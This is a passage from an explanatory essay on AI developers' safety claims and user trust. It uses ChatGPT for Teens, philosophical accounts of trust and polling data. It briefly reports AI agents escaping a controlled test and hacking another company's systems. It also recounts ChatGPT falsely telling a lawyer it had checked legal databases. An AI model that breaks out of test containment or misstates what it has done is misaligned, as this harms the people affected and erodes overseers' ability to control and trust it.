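# What AI developers owe users when they claim their systems are safe

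## Safety claims, trust and reliance

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) regularly tell the public that their systems are safe enough to use. A safety claim is a developer's public statement that a model (the trained program behind a chatbot or other AI product), or its way of building and testing models, keeps some harm acceptably unlikely. The harm may be everyday, such as bad advice to a teenager, or catastrophic, such as help with a biological weapon. Few people who hear these claims can check them, and philosophers, lawyers and AI researchers disagree about what developers owe those who cannot: proof, candour, outside inspection, a say in the decision, or only an assurance given in good faith.

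In the autumn of 2026, a parent deciding whether to let a fifteen-year-old use ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, has two contradictory public statements about its safety and no practical way to rerun the tests behind either. On August 18, OpenAI announced a version called ChatGPT for Teens and promised "stronger built-in safety protections". Parents can link their account to their child's, set quiet hours, and switch off voice, image generation and the chatbot's memory of past conversations, according to *Як правильно налаштувати батьківський контроль у ChatGPT вашої дитини*, a guide by the Ukrainian news site 24 Канал. On October 7, the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the American non-profit Common Sense Media, published its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, for which it had tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. The institute rated ChatGPT an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone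 under 18 and called on OpenAI to stop marketing the product for now. ABC News covered the findings the same day in *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026).

### Four kinds of safety claim

"Safe for teenagers" bundles together several statements, and they differ in who could verify them.

Some safety claims are about what a model will and will not do in conversation. OpenAI, for example, advertised that the teen version would act less like a "friend" and would refuse to take part in explicit sexual roleplay. A parent can test this by typing prompts, and the Youth AI Safety Institute found that the model did refuse sexual roleplay. But tests without a failure can only set an upper limit on the failure rate. If a model fails on a fraction *p* of prompts, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* independent tries is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which stays above 5% until *p* reaches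 roughly 3/*n*. A parent who tries twenty typical prompts without a failure therefore cannot rule out, at the usual 95% confidence, a failure rate of about one in seven. Four thousand tries without a failure would lower that limit to about one in 1,300, which still allows many failures across millions of conversations. These limits also apply only if the tester's prompts resemble what a distressed child would type.

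Claims about capabilities are harder for users to check, because they usually assert that a model *cannot* do something. Users can discover an ability by seeing the model use it, but they cannot show that an ability is missing. In May 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, said it had ruled out that Claude Sonnet 4 needed the company's stricter safeguards against help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It could no longer clearly rule out the danger for the more powerful Claude Opus 4, released the same day, so it applied the safeguards to that model as a precaution.

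A developer cannot fully show that its system is safe. Engineers train a model on data instead of writing its rules line by line, and nobody can yet read a trained model's workings completely. *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) points out that some surprising behaviours stay unknown until someone tries a new kind of input or trains the model further for a special purpose. The paper comes from researchers at Google, itself a large AI developer. The same limit applies to claims about how a model will behave. A developer has far more evidence than a parent does about what its model will do next year in a conversation nobody has tried, but it cannot be certain.

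Developers can know the facts about their testing and safeguards, but users mostly cannot. OpenAI tells parents that it will alert them if a teenager discusses self-harm or violence with its chatbot. According to 24 Канал, Lauren Jonas, who leads the company's work on youth and families, told reporters that staff review everything the system flags before an alert goes out and aim to finish within an hour. OpenAI can check how many reviewers it employs and how long they take, but a parent who receives no alert cannot tell whether the child is well or the alert has failed. The Youth AI Safety Institute's testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm and disordered eating on more than a dozen new parent-linked accounts and received no alerts, but few parents would run that test on their own child's account.

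The remaining safety claims are promises about the company's future conduct. According to 24 Канал, the parental controls last until OpenAI determines that the user has turned 18. The account then switches automatically to ordinary ChatGPT, its link to the parent's account ends, and the alerts stop. For the parent of a fifteen-year-old, this amounts to a promise that the controls will work for roughly three years. Nobody, including OpenAI, can verify that promise today, but OpenAI decides whether to keep it, whereas it cannot control every reply its model gives. Developers make weightier promises of this sort in their safety frameworks, which are published policies stating which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them.

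### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

A parent who says yes may be either relying or trusting. Relying means acting on the expectation that something will work. Trusting means also expecting the other party to honour a commitment or care about one's interests, so someone who trusts can be betrayed and not merely disappointed.

In her 1986 article *Trust and Antitrust*, the philosopher Annette Baier argued that trust differs from mere reliance because it depends on the other person's goodwill. Immanuel Kant's neighbours are said to have told the time by his regular habits. If he had slept in one morning, he would have disappointed them but not let them down. Baier also considers a shop where someone has poisoned food on the shelves. Customers may keep buying there because they count on the shopkeeper's concern for profit to keep poisoners out. They may also trust the shopkeeper to want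 them unharmed, at least while that wish costs no profit. A parent can likewise rely on OpenAI's fear of lawsuits and lost customers without believing that the company has any goodwill. This is sensible as long as those incentives favour the child's safety. But a friendlier chatbot may hold a lonely teenager's attention for longer, and profit could then conflict with the child's interest.

Baier also described trust as entrusting another party with the care of something valued, and with some discretion over how to look after it. A babysitter who repaints the nursery purple exceeds that discretion, even if the motive is kind. A parent who turns on alerts entrusts OpenAI's reviewers with the discretion to judge which conversations are dangerous. The parent and OpenAI may have different ideas about whether the arrangement also covers using the child's conversations to train future models, which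 24 Канал notes that parents can switch off.

The philosopher Katherine Hawley based trust on commitment, whereas Baier had based it on goodwill. Tallant (2017) quotes and amends Hawley's account in *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust*. On Hawley's account, to trust people to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet it. To distrust them is to believe that they have the commitment but not rely on them to meet it. Neither attitude fits where there is no commitment. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* discusses the example of somebody who regularly eats a colleague's surplus lunch. That person has no grounds for complaint if the colleague finishes the food one day, but would if the colleague had promised to bring lunch.

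Tallant's amendment concerns people who decline an offer. Tallant argues that they distrust the other party only if they decline because they doubt it will deliver. A shopper may believe an online retailer's promise to deliver by Christmas and still buy from the local store out of loyalty to local business, without distrusting the retailer. Likewise, a parent who forbids chatbots in order to limit screen time has passed no judgement on OpenAI. It seems equally true that a parent who allows a chatbot because every classmate has one need not trust the company, so usage figures are weak evidence of how many people trust a product's maker.

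Hawley's account is easier to apply to companies, because it is hard to tell whether a corporation has goodwill, while a safety claim is a dated statement. Her account has the awkward consequence that a developer could avoid breaking commitments by making very few. This is less of a problem because Hawley defines commitment broadly, so commitments can come from roles as well as promises. A firm that sells a product for teenagers has arguably taken on some commitments, even if its announcement doesn't mention them.

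Trustworthiness is the competence, honesty and reliability that make a party deserve trust, whether or not anyone trusts it. These three tests come from the philosopher Onora O'Neill. In her part of a British Academy briefing, O'Neill and Bardrick's *Trust, Trustworthiness And Transparency* (2017), she applies them to corporations, asking whether they are honest in their claims and commitments, competent at the relevant tasks, and reliable in both. A company can pass one test and fail another. For example, OpenAI's staff could be honest about aiming to alert parents within an hour while the software that flags conversations misses most of the dangerous ones.

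O'Neill argues for well-placed trust and well-placed mistrust, not simply more trust. Bernie Madoff's investors trusted him, and he took billions of dollars from them over almost two decades. The closest an outsider can come to well-placed trust is well-founded trust, which matches the evidence they have of the other party's trustworthiness. How much evidence that requires is disputed. Baier asked for good grounds for confidence in the other's goodwill, "or at least the absence of good grounds" for expecting ill will or indifference. Much of the argument about AI developers concerns the difference between these two standards. Under default trust, a user accepts a developer's safety claim unless there is a specific reason to doubt it. If the burden of proof is on the developer, it must supply the evidence, and its claim fails if the evidence falls short. What makes people trust in practice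 is a question for psychology, and the answer may match neither standard. Manzini and colleagues observe that the more evidence a person has, the less they need to trust anyone. A developer that could prove its safety claims outright would therefore not be asking for trust.

### Whether anyone can trust a machine

Some philosophers think people who say they trust ChatGPT are making a category mistake, which means applying a concept to a kind of thing it cannot fit. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) accepts that AI can meet some of the conditions for trust, since a person can be confident that an AI will do something, believe it competent, and be vulnerable if it fails. But trust also involves the possibility of betrayal and an expectation about the trusted party's motives, and Ryan argues that AI fails here on both of the main accounts. On one account, trust involves expecting goodwill, which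 AI cannot have because nothing matters to it. On the other, trust involves expecting the other party to do what it ought to do, which requires a party that can appropriately be blamed, and a program cannot be.

On a less demanding account, trust is just a rational bet on someone's future behaviour, and AI easily meets that standard. Ryan replies that this describes reliance, not trust. Women may be able to rely on a sexist employer who treats them well only because he fears the law, but they have no reason to trust him.

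Bryson (2018) argues in *AI & Global Governance* that trust is a relationship between peers and that companies that present AI as a responsible party will use it to escape blame for the damage it does. Bryson says these companies should document how they built and tested their software, monitor it in use, and be liable unless they can prove they took due care.

Parts of this argument are dated. Bryson wrote that we can know how likely an AI system is to perform its assigned task, "and only that task", which describes a narrow tool far better than a chatbot that will discuss anything. Ryan explicitly limited the argument to narrow AI. Manzini and colleagues argue further that reliance presupposes regular, predictable behaviour, which modern AI often lacks, and that trust belongs in conditions of uncertainty. That does not seem enough to defend the idea of trusting machines, because a frayed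 rope is unpredictable too, and the right conclusion is that nobody should rely on it.

A more promising reply is that trust in a product is trust in the people who make and check it. Durán and Pozzi (2025), in *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, discuss two versions of this view. Philip Nickel holds that a doctor who lets a diagnostic program settle some questions is trusting, through the program, its designers, who are obliged to make it work as it should. Margit Sutrop says that talk of trusting AI is talk of trusting the individuals and institutions responsible for it. Durán and Pozzi object that systems which learn can behave in ways their engineers did not foresee, so it is unclear how far users should feel betrayed by the engineers. This is a good reason not to blame developers for every surprise, but a much weaker reason not to hold them to their safety claims, since a company that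 cannot foresee what its model will do can say so or claim less.

Ryan accepts this shift of trust from the machine to its makers. In Ryan's example, eBay users rely on the site's algorithms but trust the company. Philosophers who deny that anyone can trust a machine and those who trace that trust back to its makers therefore agree that the makers are the ones being trusted.

Hawley came to question whether anyone can trust a *group*, partly because an organisation's statements come out of internal procedures rather than from a speaker freely choosing words. Bennett (2023), in *Trusting groups*, answers with the example of a factory that may be polluting a town's water. A resident can test the waste water, study the evidence the owner files with the regulator, or take the company at its word. Only the last option makes the resident depend on words that the company chose and could have chosen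 in order to mislead. The parent can likewise try thousands of prompts, read the system card (the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests, results and safeguards), or believe the announcement.

Bennett concedes that resentment towards a corporation may be misplaced, because a corporation harms people without meaning anything personal by it. But it can still make sense to trust one, because on Bennett's account trust requires only that the other party can make commitments, deliver on them and respond to reasons. Companies do this when they sign contracts, follow regulations or change course after a complaint. Trusting a company's staff cannot always replace trusting the company, since decent people may work in an organisation too dysfunctional to keep its commitments. An AI developer can therefore make commitments to others and break them, whatever one concludes about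 the AI system itself.

### Who has a claim on the developer

Users have the most obvious claim. They include the teenager and, in a looser sense, the parent who decides on the teenager's behalf. In an example from Hawley that fits the parent well, a friend promises your daughter a lift home from a party, and you drink several glasses of wine because you are counting on it. You are trusting the friend to keep a promise, even though it wasn't made to you. Users can also refuse to use the tool, though a child whose school or friends expect it may be worse off for refusing.

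People affected by a product they do not use have no such choice. Ryan notes that people who delegate no tasks to AI are still vulnerable to it. OpenAI's parental alerts cover violence as well as self-harm, so if a ChatGPT user talks about attacking a classmate, that classmate has a strong interest in whether the alert is sent. The classmate never opened an account or accepted any terms, and may never have heard the safety claim. Anything the developer owes this person therefore cannot be based on their trust.

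Members of the public have a different kind of claim on developers, because as citizens they share in deciding which risks their society will take. They have this claim even if no particular person has been harmed. It is strongest where the possible harm is catastrophic, such as a pandemic, because nobody can avoid such harm just by not using the product. One person can belong to all of these groups, so a developer might meet its duty to someone as a customer but fail the same person as a citizen.

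A developer that passes O'Neill's tests might still owe these people a demonstration that it does. Purves, Sturm and Madock argue in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence* that giving public evidence of competence and of responsiveness to the moral facts is part of what makes an AI system trustworthy. The child safety experts in Bonifacic (2026), *Child safety experts are skeptical of OpenAI's ChatGPT for Teens*, similarly say that OpenAI must prove it can be trusted before products like this one get the benefit of the doubt. Someone who favours default trust would ask the doubters to give their reasons first. Others would have the developer submit a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting) to a regulator before release, tell users plainly what its tests cannot detect before they rely on the product,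 or win the public's agreement before it builds the system.

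## How users who cannot inspect a model come to trust it

A parent who cannot examine ChatGPT's workings still has other information about it. They may have used it for months, and they know the company's name, see what other families do, follow the news, and have OpenAI's assurance that it is safe. This information is evidence about safety only to the extent that it would probably have been different if the model were unsafe. A good impression should not change anyone's mind if a dangerous model would have made the same one.

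### What an assurance is worth

A developer's assurance that a model is safe should raise a user's confidence only slightly if unsafe models get the same assurance almost as often as safe ones. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a user thinks a new model is 70% likely to be safe before its developer gives an assurance that it is. Suppose also that safe models always get such an assurance and unsafe ones get it 90% of the time, because the developer either missed the problem or kept quiet about it. Out of 1,000 such models, all 700 safe ones and 270 of the 300 unsafe ones would come with an assurance. The user's confidence should therefore rise to 700/970, or about 72%.

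A check that most unsafe models fail can raise a user's confidence well above what the developer's word alone supports. If the developer's word leaves a user 70% confident that a model is safe, and 95% of safe models and 20% of unsafe ones pass the check, a pass raises that confidence to about 92%. If 80% of unsafe models pass instead of 20%, it rises only to about 73%.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the general result:

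odds of safety afterwards = odds of safety before × P(evidence | safe) / P(evidence | unsafe)

The user starts with odds of 7 to 3. The assurance multiplies them by about 1.1, the lenient check by about 1.2 and the strict check by 4.75. The formula has no separate term for the developer's sincerity. An honest company with poor tests can give as many false assurances as a dishonest company with good ones.

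The example also suggests why developers rarely stay silent about safety. Every safe model in it comes with an assurance, so a user could conclude that a model without one was unsafe. A user who hears that a model "passed its safety tests" seldom knows how strict those tests were, and for rare harms the developer may not know either.

### Using the product and talking to it

Experience is good evidence of everyday competence. Someone who has used a chatbot for six months knows whether it is helpful, polite, and accurate on subjects they can check. They know much less about rare failures. Suppose they send ten prompts a day, about 1,800 over the six months, to a model that fails dangerously once in 100,000 prompts. They have a 98% chance of seeing no dangerous failure. With a model ten times safer, the chance is 99.8%, so six months without one barely helps them tell the two models apart.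 Yet *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports that ChatGPT was already receiving over a billion queries a day, and at that volume one failure in 100,000 would mean more than 10,000 dangerous failures daily.

Even this overstates how much users can learn from experience, because it treats each user's prompts as a random sample. Dangerous failures are likely to cluster in conversations that most people never have. A parent who asks ChatGPT for recipes learns almost nothing about how it answers a teenager who is thinking about suicide. The problem is worse for catastrophic harms, since a model that could help somebody build a biological weapon would seem safe to everyone who never asked for that help.

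Magnus points out in *On trusting chatbots* that engineers may adjust a chatbot between one use and the next, even without a major update. Part of a user's experience may therefore be with a system that no longer exists. When a chatbot stops giving an answer that caused a public outcry, outsiders cannot tell whether it has improved generally or the developer has fixed only that answer.

A chatbot's manner can also encourage trust. Style used to be a fair guide to knowledge, since, as Magnus notes, somebody who can write like a physicist probably knows some physics. But a language model learns physicists' style from their texts and can keep that style when the physics is wrong. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues argue in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models* that the form of the conversation can lead some users to trust answers more than they should. ChatGPT refers to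 itself as "I", the exchange flows easily, a pause before an answer can feel like thought, and replies appear word by word, as if someone were typing.

There is some evidence that people's impressions of AI are correlated with their trust in it. Between May 2023 and August 2024, Cheng and colleagues asked Americans for the best metaphor for how AI works and collected nearly 12,000 usable answers. They scored the answers using language models, and the metaphors became 34% more humanlike and 41% warmer over the period. These scores and the type of metaphor (a "god", a "brain", a "thief") together accounted for about a fifth of the variation in people's trust. The study cannot show which came first, since people who already trust AI may choose warmer metaphors. Manzini and colleagues cite research in which humanlike behaviour made up for poor reliability in users' eyes. A chatbot's warmth is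 not evidence that it is safe, because a developer can choose how warm it sounds without making it any safer.

Some users ask the chatbot whether it is safe. The reply mostly reflects the text it learned from, the developer's training and any instructions the developer has added, so it is close to a repeat of the company's own assurance. Magnus recounts a case from 2023 in which two American lawyers submitted court opinions that ChatGPT had invented. One of them had asked it whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had double-checked them in legal databases, which it could not access. Many chatbots can now search for sources, so a similar reply about a court case might be based on an actual search today. But searching would not let a chatbot observe how it behaves in millions of other people's conversations.

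### Brands, crowds and the news

A company's reputation reflects what it has done before, often in a different business. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) reports a May 2026 survey of 1,566 registered American voters about eight technology companies, conducted by the consultancy behind the paper and the polling firm co/efficient. Favourable views of Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft exceeded unfavourable ones by an average of 20 points. Net views of Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and X/xAI were negative by 20 to 42 points. Google was the most trusted company for online search, chosen by 54% of voters. It also ranked first for developing AI responsibly, but only 10% chose it, and 59% chose none of the eight or were unsure.

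Bad reputations carry over too. Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in August 2026 that the public's negative view of AI was "fundamentally a crisis of trust" with causes going back decades. In Australia, distrust of OpenAI grew quickly without any single scandal, the lifestyle site Man of Many reports from data by the pollster Roy Morgan. People were worried about privacy, greed and what AI companies might do next. These worries may be reasonable, but they are little help in judging whether one model is safer than another. Still, a company with a good reputation has something to lose, which is a reason to expect it to be careful where customers would notice if it weren't.

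Popularity is weaker evidence of safety. In February 2026, 44% of American adults used ChatGPT and 6% used Claude, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Usage depends on convenience, price, early arrival and what a school or employer provides, so the difference doesn't show that ChatGPT was seven times safer. Widespread use could in principle be an excellent safety test, because millions of people would together encounter a one-in-100,000 failure constantly. But each user sees only their own conversations, so somebody has to collect the failures and publish them.

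News reports help users decide whether to trust a model, but they cover only the incidents that someone discovered, disclosed and thought worth printing, so they can make a candid company look worse than a secretive one. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and hacked into another company's systems, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. A user who marks OpenAI down for this is right that something went wrong, but a rival that never looked for such behaviour, or found it and kept quiet, would still have a clean record. In *Closing the AI Trust Gap*, Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues (2026) see the same problem with system cards, because a firm that documents its model's weaknesses gives a list of them to regulators, competitors and people who might sue, while a firm that publishes little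 avoids that risk.

### Labels and certificates

"ChatGPT for Teens" is a sort of label written by the seller. Papakonstantinou and colleagues argue that AI has become what the economist George Akerlof called a market for lemons. Buyers cannot tell good products from bad ones with the same marketing, so they discount every seller's claims, and careful firms get little reward. They propose independent certification based on what happens when people use a system. They compare this to car safety, where drivers rely on standards and tests that the car had to pass rather than on the dealer's word.

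A certificate covers only what the certifier examined, though buyers may assume it covers more. It might cover the company's procedures but not their results, or a model tested before release but not the product a teenager uses six months later. Its value also depends on how many unsafe systems would have earned it, and on who pays and controls the evaluator. The Digital Trust Council, which published the paper, exists to promote this kind of trust and so is not neutral about certification, but its argument should be judged on its merits. Certification will not persuade everyone. *AI chatbots* (2026), a survey of Americans and Britons by the security software company F-Secure, found that 51% of non-users said even a strong security guarantee would not get them to use a chatbot.

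### What users would need evidence about

Manzini and colleagues distinguish trust in an AI assistant from trust in its developer. Both can rest on competence or on what they call alignment, meaning that the trusted party's values, interests or incentives fit the user's. A parent therefore needs answers to four questions. Can ChatGPT recognise that a teenager is in danger? Does it respond in the teenager's interest? Does OpenAI have the skill to build and test a system that does both? Does OpenAI want to, even when it would be more profitable not to?

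Whether users can trust an AI assistant and whether they can trust its developer are separate questions. One of the paper's examples is a medical assistant that learned from an internet forum where amateurs discuss their symptoms. Its advice sounds convincing but is unsafe, which its developer never intended. Another is a travel assistant that steers users towards airlines and hotels that have paid for this. The assistant is working as designed, and the conflict of interest lies with the developer. A traveller who enjoyed the holiday might never find out. The paper adds that research on trust in AI often neglects misplaced trust in the developer's competence. A company can mean well and still be unable to fulfil the technical assurances it gives.

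They then ask for evidence at three levels:

- The design of the assistant, including safety research, thorough testing, and studies of whether features such as a friendly voice give people mistaken ideas about what it can do.
- The developer's practices, including published plans for handling risks, internal reviewers, testers who work independently of the people building the model, and monitoring after release.
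- Governance by third parties, including regulators, auditors and standards bodies that can check the company's work, hold it to account and give users a way to seek redress.

Each level makes up for weaknesses in the one before it. Designers cannot foresee everything that people will do with an assistant, so the organisation has to keep monitoring it. But the organisation has commercial goals and some legitimate secrets, so outsiders have to monitor the organisation too. Even together, the three levels provide only a signal of trustworthiness, not proof.

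The paper draws on a distinction between trust and confidence that fits this situation. A patient who knows nothing about the motives of hospital staff can still be confident of decent treatment because of professional rules, licences and the law. By the same reasoning, people who cannot judge the other side's motives should be able to depend on guarantees that reduce their need for trust, especially where interests may conflict. This position is notable coming from researchers employed by Google, because it implies that users should not have to take Google's good intentions on faith.

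In this account, trust is "justified" if a user has good reason to trust, but a user who withholds trust is not necessarily making a mistake. The account also does not specify how much testing is enough. Because developers write much of the evidence for regulators and specialists, ordinary users still need someone to explain what it means.

### Choosing between experts

Expert opinion reflects knowledge that users lack, but experts on AI disagree, and many of the best informed work for the developers. Even when experts agree, people do not always follow them. *Tech's own goal*, in IPS Journal, reports that about 88% of scientists in one American survey considered genetically modified food safe, while the share of the American public that thought so fell to 37% by 2014 and 27% by 2020. The article's explanation is that public trust depends heavily on confidence in the institutions that develop,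 sell and regulate a technology.

The philosopher Alvin Goldman's 2001 article *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* lists five kinds of evidence a layperson can use when two experts disagree: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, third parties' appraisals of the experts (including credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

Laypeople often cannot follow the arguments, but they may be able to see whether each side answers the other's criticisms. A parent with no technical knowledge can check whether OpenAI explains why alerts never came in the Youth AI Safety Institute's tests or only repeats that it takes safety seriously. Goldman regarded a good performance in such exchanges as only indirect evidence of expertise, and a large communications department can improve a company's performance. Experiments on disclaimers and balanced messages,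 discussed later, test how well people cope with this kind of persuasion.

Counting experts is useful only if they form their views at least partly independently. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose disciples believe whatever he says. Their agreement adds no evidence, because they would have agreed with him whether or not he was right. In the illustrative example above, a hundred employees repeating the developer's assurance would leave the user at 72%. Ten sources, each as weak as the developer but making mistakes independently, would raise the figure to about 87%. Several AI companies that use similar tests and face similar commercial pressure fall somewhere between these cases. Many specialists outside the companies are doubtful. Papakonstantinou and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew report in which 55% of the AI experts surveyed had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use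 AI responsibly.

Credentials work well in medicine, where a patient can check whether a doctor has a licence and which bodies back it. AI has no equally settled system, and Manzini and colleagues note that it lacks a tradition of well-defined standards. Outstanding qualifications in machine learning are good evidence that a developer's staff can build a powerful model, but much weaker evidence that they can judge how it will affect a depressed fifteen-year-old.

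The public already considers AI companies' motives. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reports a May 2026 poll of 2,064 American adults. Large majorities thought that gaining power and replacing human workers were among AI companies' motives for encouraging people to use AI. Smaller majorities thought the same of advancing science and making tasks easier. A developer benefits when people believe its safety claims. Its critics have interests too, since advocacy groups need attention and security firms have products to sell.

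For this reason, statements deserve extra weight when the speaker gives something up to make them. According to The Straits Times, in September 2026 a researcher at Anthropic publicly resigned over fears that AI could wipe out humanity, and Evan Hubinger, a scientist at the company, put the chance of this within a decade at more than 10%. Giving up a job at a leading AI company is hard to explain as a way of advertising how powerful the technology is, even if talk of extinction can have that effect. Neither warning was about whether today's chatbots give teenagers bad advice, so a parent should not treat them as evidence on that question.

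Goldman thought that track records might be a layperson's best evidence. Few people can follow an astronomer's calculations, but anyone can see whether a predicted eclipse happens. Some safety claims allow a similar test. If OpenAI says that it aims to review flagged conversations within an hour, outsiders can eventually learn whether parents received alerts in time. They can also compare a company's dated promises with what it later did. But a track record is nearly useless for judging protection against catastrophic harms. No developer has yet caused an AI-assisted pandemic, so outsiders cannot use that record to tell effective safeguards from ones that would fail the first serious attempt.

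### Using products from companies one distrusts

Surveys suggest that these routes have not persuaded most Americans. Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults on February 17–23, 2026, how much confidence they had in US companies "to develop and use artificial intelligence (AI) responsibly". Only 8% answered "a great deal" or "quite a bit", and 25% answered "some". Another 59% had little or no confidence, with 38% answering "not too much" and 21% saying they had none. The total was also 59% in August 2024, a figure often cited as Pew 2025. But *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), the report on the survey, found that 65% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans lacked confidence, whereas the parties had hardly differed two years earlier.

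The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey put more pointed questions to 1,099 American adults between May and July 2023. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, report that trust in the companies behind AI systems averaged 3.42 on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much"). Respondents also said whether they trusted the creators of large language models to "put safety over profits". Counting "no" as 1, "not sure" as 4 and "yes" as 7, the average was 3.19. Trust in large language models themselves averaged 3.99, on a scale with slightly different wording. Trust in the industry and trust in the technology, the two targets that Manzini and colleagues separate, were closely connected, with a correlation of 0.67 (1 would mean that they rose and fell together perfectly).

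Two polls from September 2026 give bleaker figures. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, found that 45% of American adults had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies and 29% had "not so much", a total of 74%. The Straits Times reports that in a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on September 20, 73% worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm to society. These figures are not evidence of a sudden fall from Pew's 59%, because the polls asked different questions. Quinnipiac asked about leaders and Reuters/Ipsos asked about worry, while Pew asked about all US companies that develop or use AI, which could include a respondent's bank.

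The polling company Morning Consult finds distrust on this scale almost entirely in rich English-speaking countries. In Japan, ChatGPT and Google's Gemini each increased their share of users by 15.5 percentage points within a year, and trust also rose, according to its *AI Trust Report 2026* (2026).

In the United States, use has grown without any such rise in trust. Pew found that 49% of adults used chatbots in February 2026, whereas 33% had ever used one in August 2024. Since 59% of adults have little or no confidence in the companies, at least 8% must both use chatbots and lack that confidence. That is about one user in six, and the true share is probably much larger, because the overlap would be this small only if every non-user lacked confidence. Ipsos' *People don't trust AI tools, but use them anyway* reports that two in three AI users said they did not trust the tools themselves but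 used them anyway.

This is not irrational in itself. A person can rely on a chatbot to rewrite an email without trusting anybody, because a bad result is easy to spot and does little harm. Distrust does keep some people away. In Pew's survey, 45% of non-users gave doubts about accuracy as a major reason, though 60% said they were not interested. But people also use chatbots where mistakes are harder to notice. In the same survey, 42% of chatbot users had asked for medical advice and 20% had sought emotional support or advice. Wary users do not always check the answers, either. In F-Secure's survey, nearly 90% felt responsible for checking a chatbot's answers, yet 35.5% of users rarely or never checked an answer that sounded confident.

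## The case for trusting developers by default

People who act on a chatbot's answers without checking them are treating its maker's assurances as true, even if they say they distrust the maker. Defenders of default trust think this is usually reasonable unless there is a specific reason for doubt. On their view, OpenAI, for example, owes a parent honesty and reasonable care, but not proof that its system is safe. Three arguments support this view, and each could succeed even if the others failed.

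### Learning from what others say

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) lists things he believes without having the evidence, including the link between smoking and lung cancer and the claim that nuclear power plants are not safe enough. Anyone could look into one such belief, but nobody has time to look into them all, and many people could not follow the evidence if they had it. Someone who thought everything through alone would have cruder and less tested beliefs than someone who deferred to experts.

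Thomas Reid, an eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher, thought that people are born trusting. In a passage quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony*, he argued that children are the most trusting and become warier with experience, whereas trust learned from experience would grow with age.

C. A. J. Coady added that nobody could check other people's reliability from scratch. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* gives the example of asking Bill to confirm what Alice says, then asking Carly to confirm that Bill is reliable. Eventually you must take somebody's word or reason in a circle.

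In 1993 the philosopher Tyler Burge turned this thought into a rule, the Acceptance Principle, which says that people are entitled to accept what someone presents to them as true if they understand it and have no stronger reason not to. Graham (2016), in *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony*, explains that for Burge this entitlement depends on speakers being reliable in normal conditions, but persists in abnormal ones as long as the listener has no reason to notice the difference. A parent deceived by a dishonest company may therefore have been entitled to believe it.

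The conclusion that users may trust developers by default doesn't settle what developers owe users. If anything, it increases the developer's duty, because careless claims do more harm when people may take a company's word more freely.

The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker, the presumption's best-known critic, calls it "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating" in *Against Gullibility* (1994). She agrees with Coady that nobody can independently show that people in general tell the truth, but thinks a listener needs only enough evidence that this speaker is sincere and competent on this occasion. A speaker is competent if what she sincerely said on the subject would be true.

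Fricker asks listeners to stay alert enough to notice signs of dishonesty or error, but not to investigate everyone they meet. An alert listener may assume that a speaker is sincere, and that she is competent on everyday matters such as her own name or what she had for breakfast. On subjects where people are often wrong, the listener needs specific knowledge of the speaker's abilities and situation. Fricker adds that we are less willing to skip such checks when a lot depends on the answer. Freedman (2015) builds a theory on that last point in *Testimony and Epistemic Risk*, arguing that the evidence a listener needs is proportional to their interest in the matter.

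The safety of a new AI model is not an everyday matter, so on Fricker's account readers should not presume that a developer is competent to judge it. They also have less reason to presume sincerity than they would face to face. Fricker thinks a speaker's manner very often reveals a lie, but readers can't observe anyone's manner in a press release edited by lawyers. They can only compare the company's statements with each other, with its record and with its interests.

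Her standard may be too strict for ordinary life. A traveller who asks a stranger the way to a hotel seems justified in believing the answer, despite knowing almost nothing about the stranger. The Stanford Encyclopedia also reports evidence from psychology that people are poor at recognising false statements. If so, monitoring may achieve little. The philosophers Sanford Goldberg and David Henderson reply that someone can accept the presumption and still require listeners to be alert. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the remaining dispute may be mostly about labels.

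Both sides agree that the missing alerts are a specific reason for doubt, which a parent who has read the Youth AI Safety Institute's report should not ignore, even if they trust developers by default. They disagree about whether parents who have heard only OpenAI's announcement should trust it.

Hardwig's argument also requires that a layperson have good reason to think the expert has done the necessary inquiry, and that a chain of people relying on each other's word end with somebody who has the evidence. In an example from Goldman, you sit in a parked car with your eyes closed while a man nearby describes the passing traffic. You may believe him until you open your eyes and see that he is wearing a blindfold. A developer can have the evidence to report that its model refused 4,000 test prompts, but nobody has enough evidence to establish that no one will ever get dangerous help from the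 model.

Marchal, Chan and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research (2026) also start from Hardwig's point that everyone depends on other people's expertise. Yet their paper on AI systems that gather and produce knowledge, *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, concludes that trust in such systems should rest on properties that can be verified, such as demonstrated competence. Depending on experts doesn't by itself justify taking their word without such evidence.

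### When the speaker has something to sell

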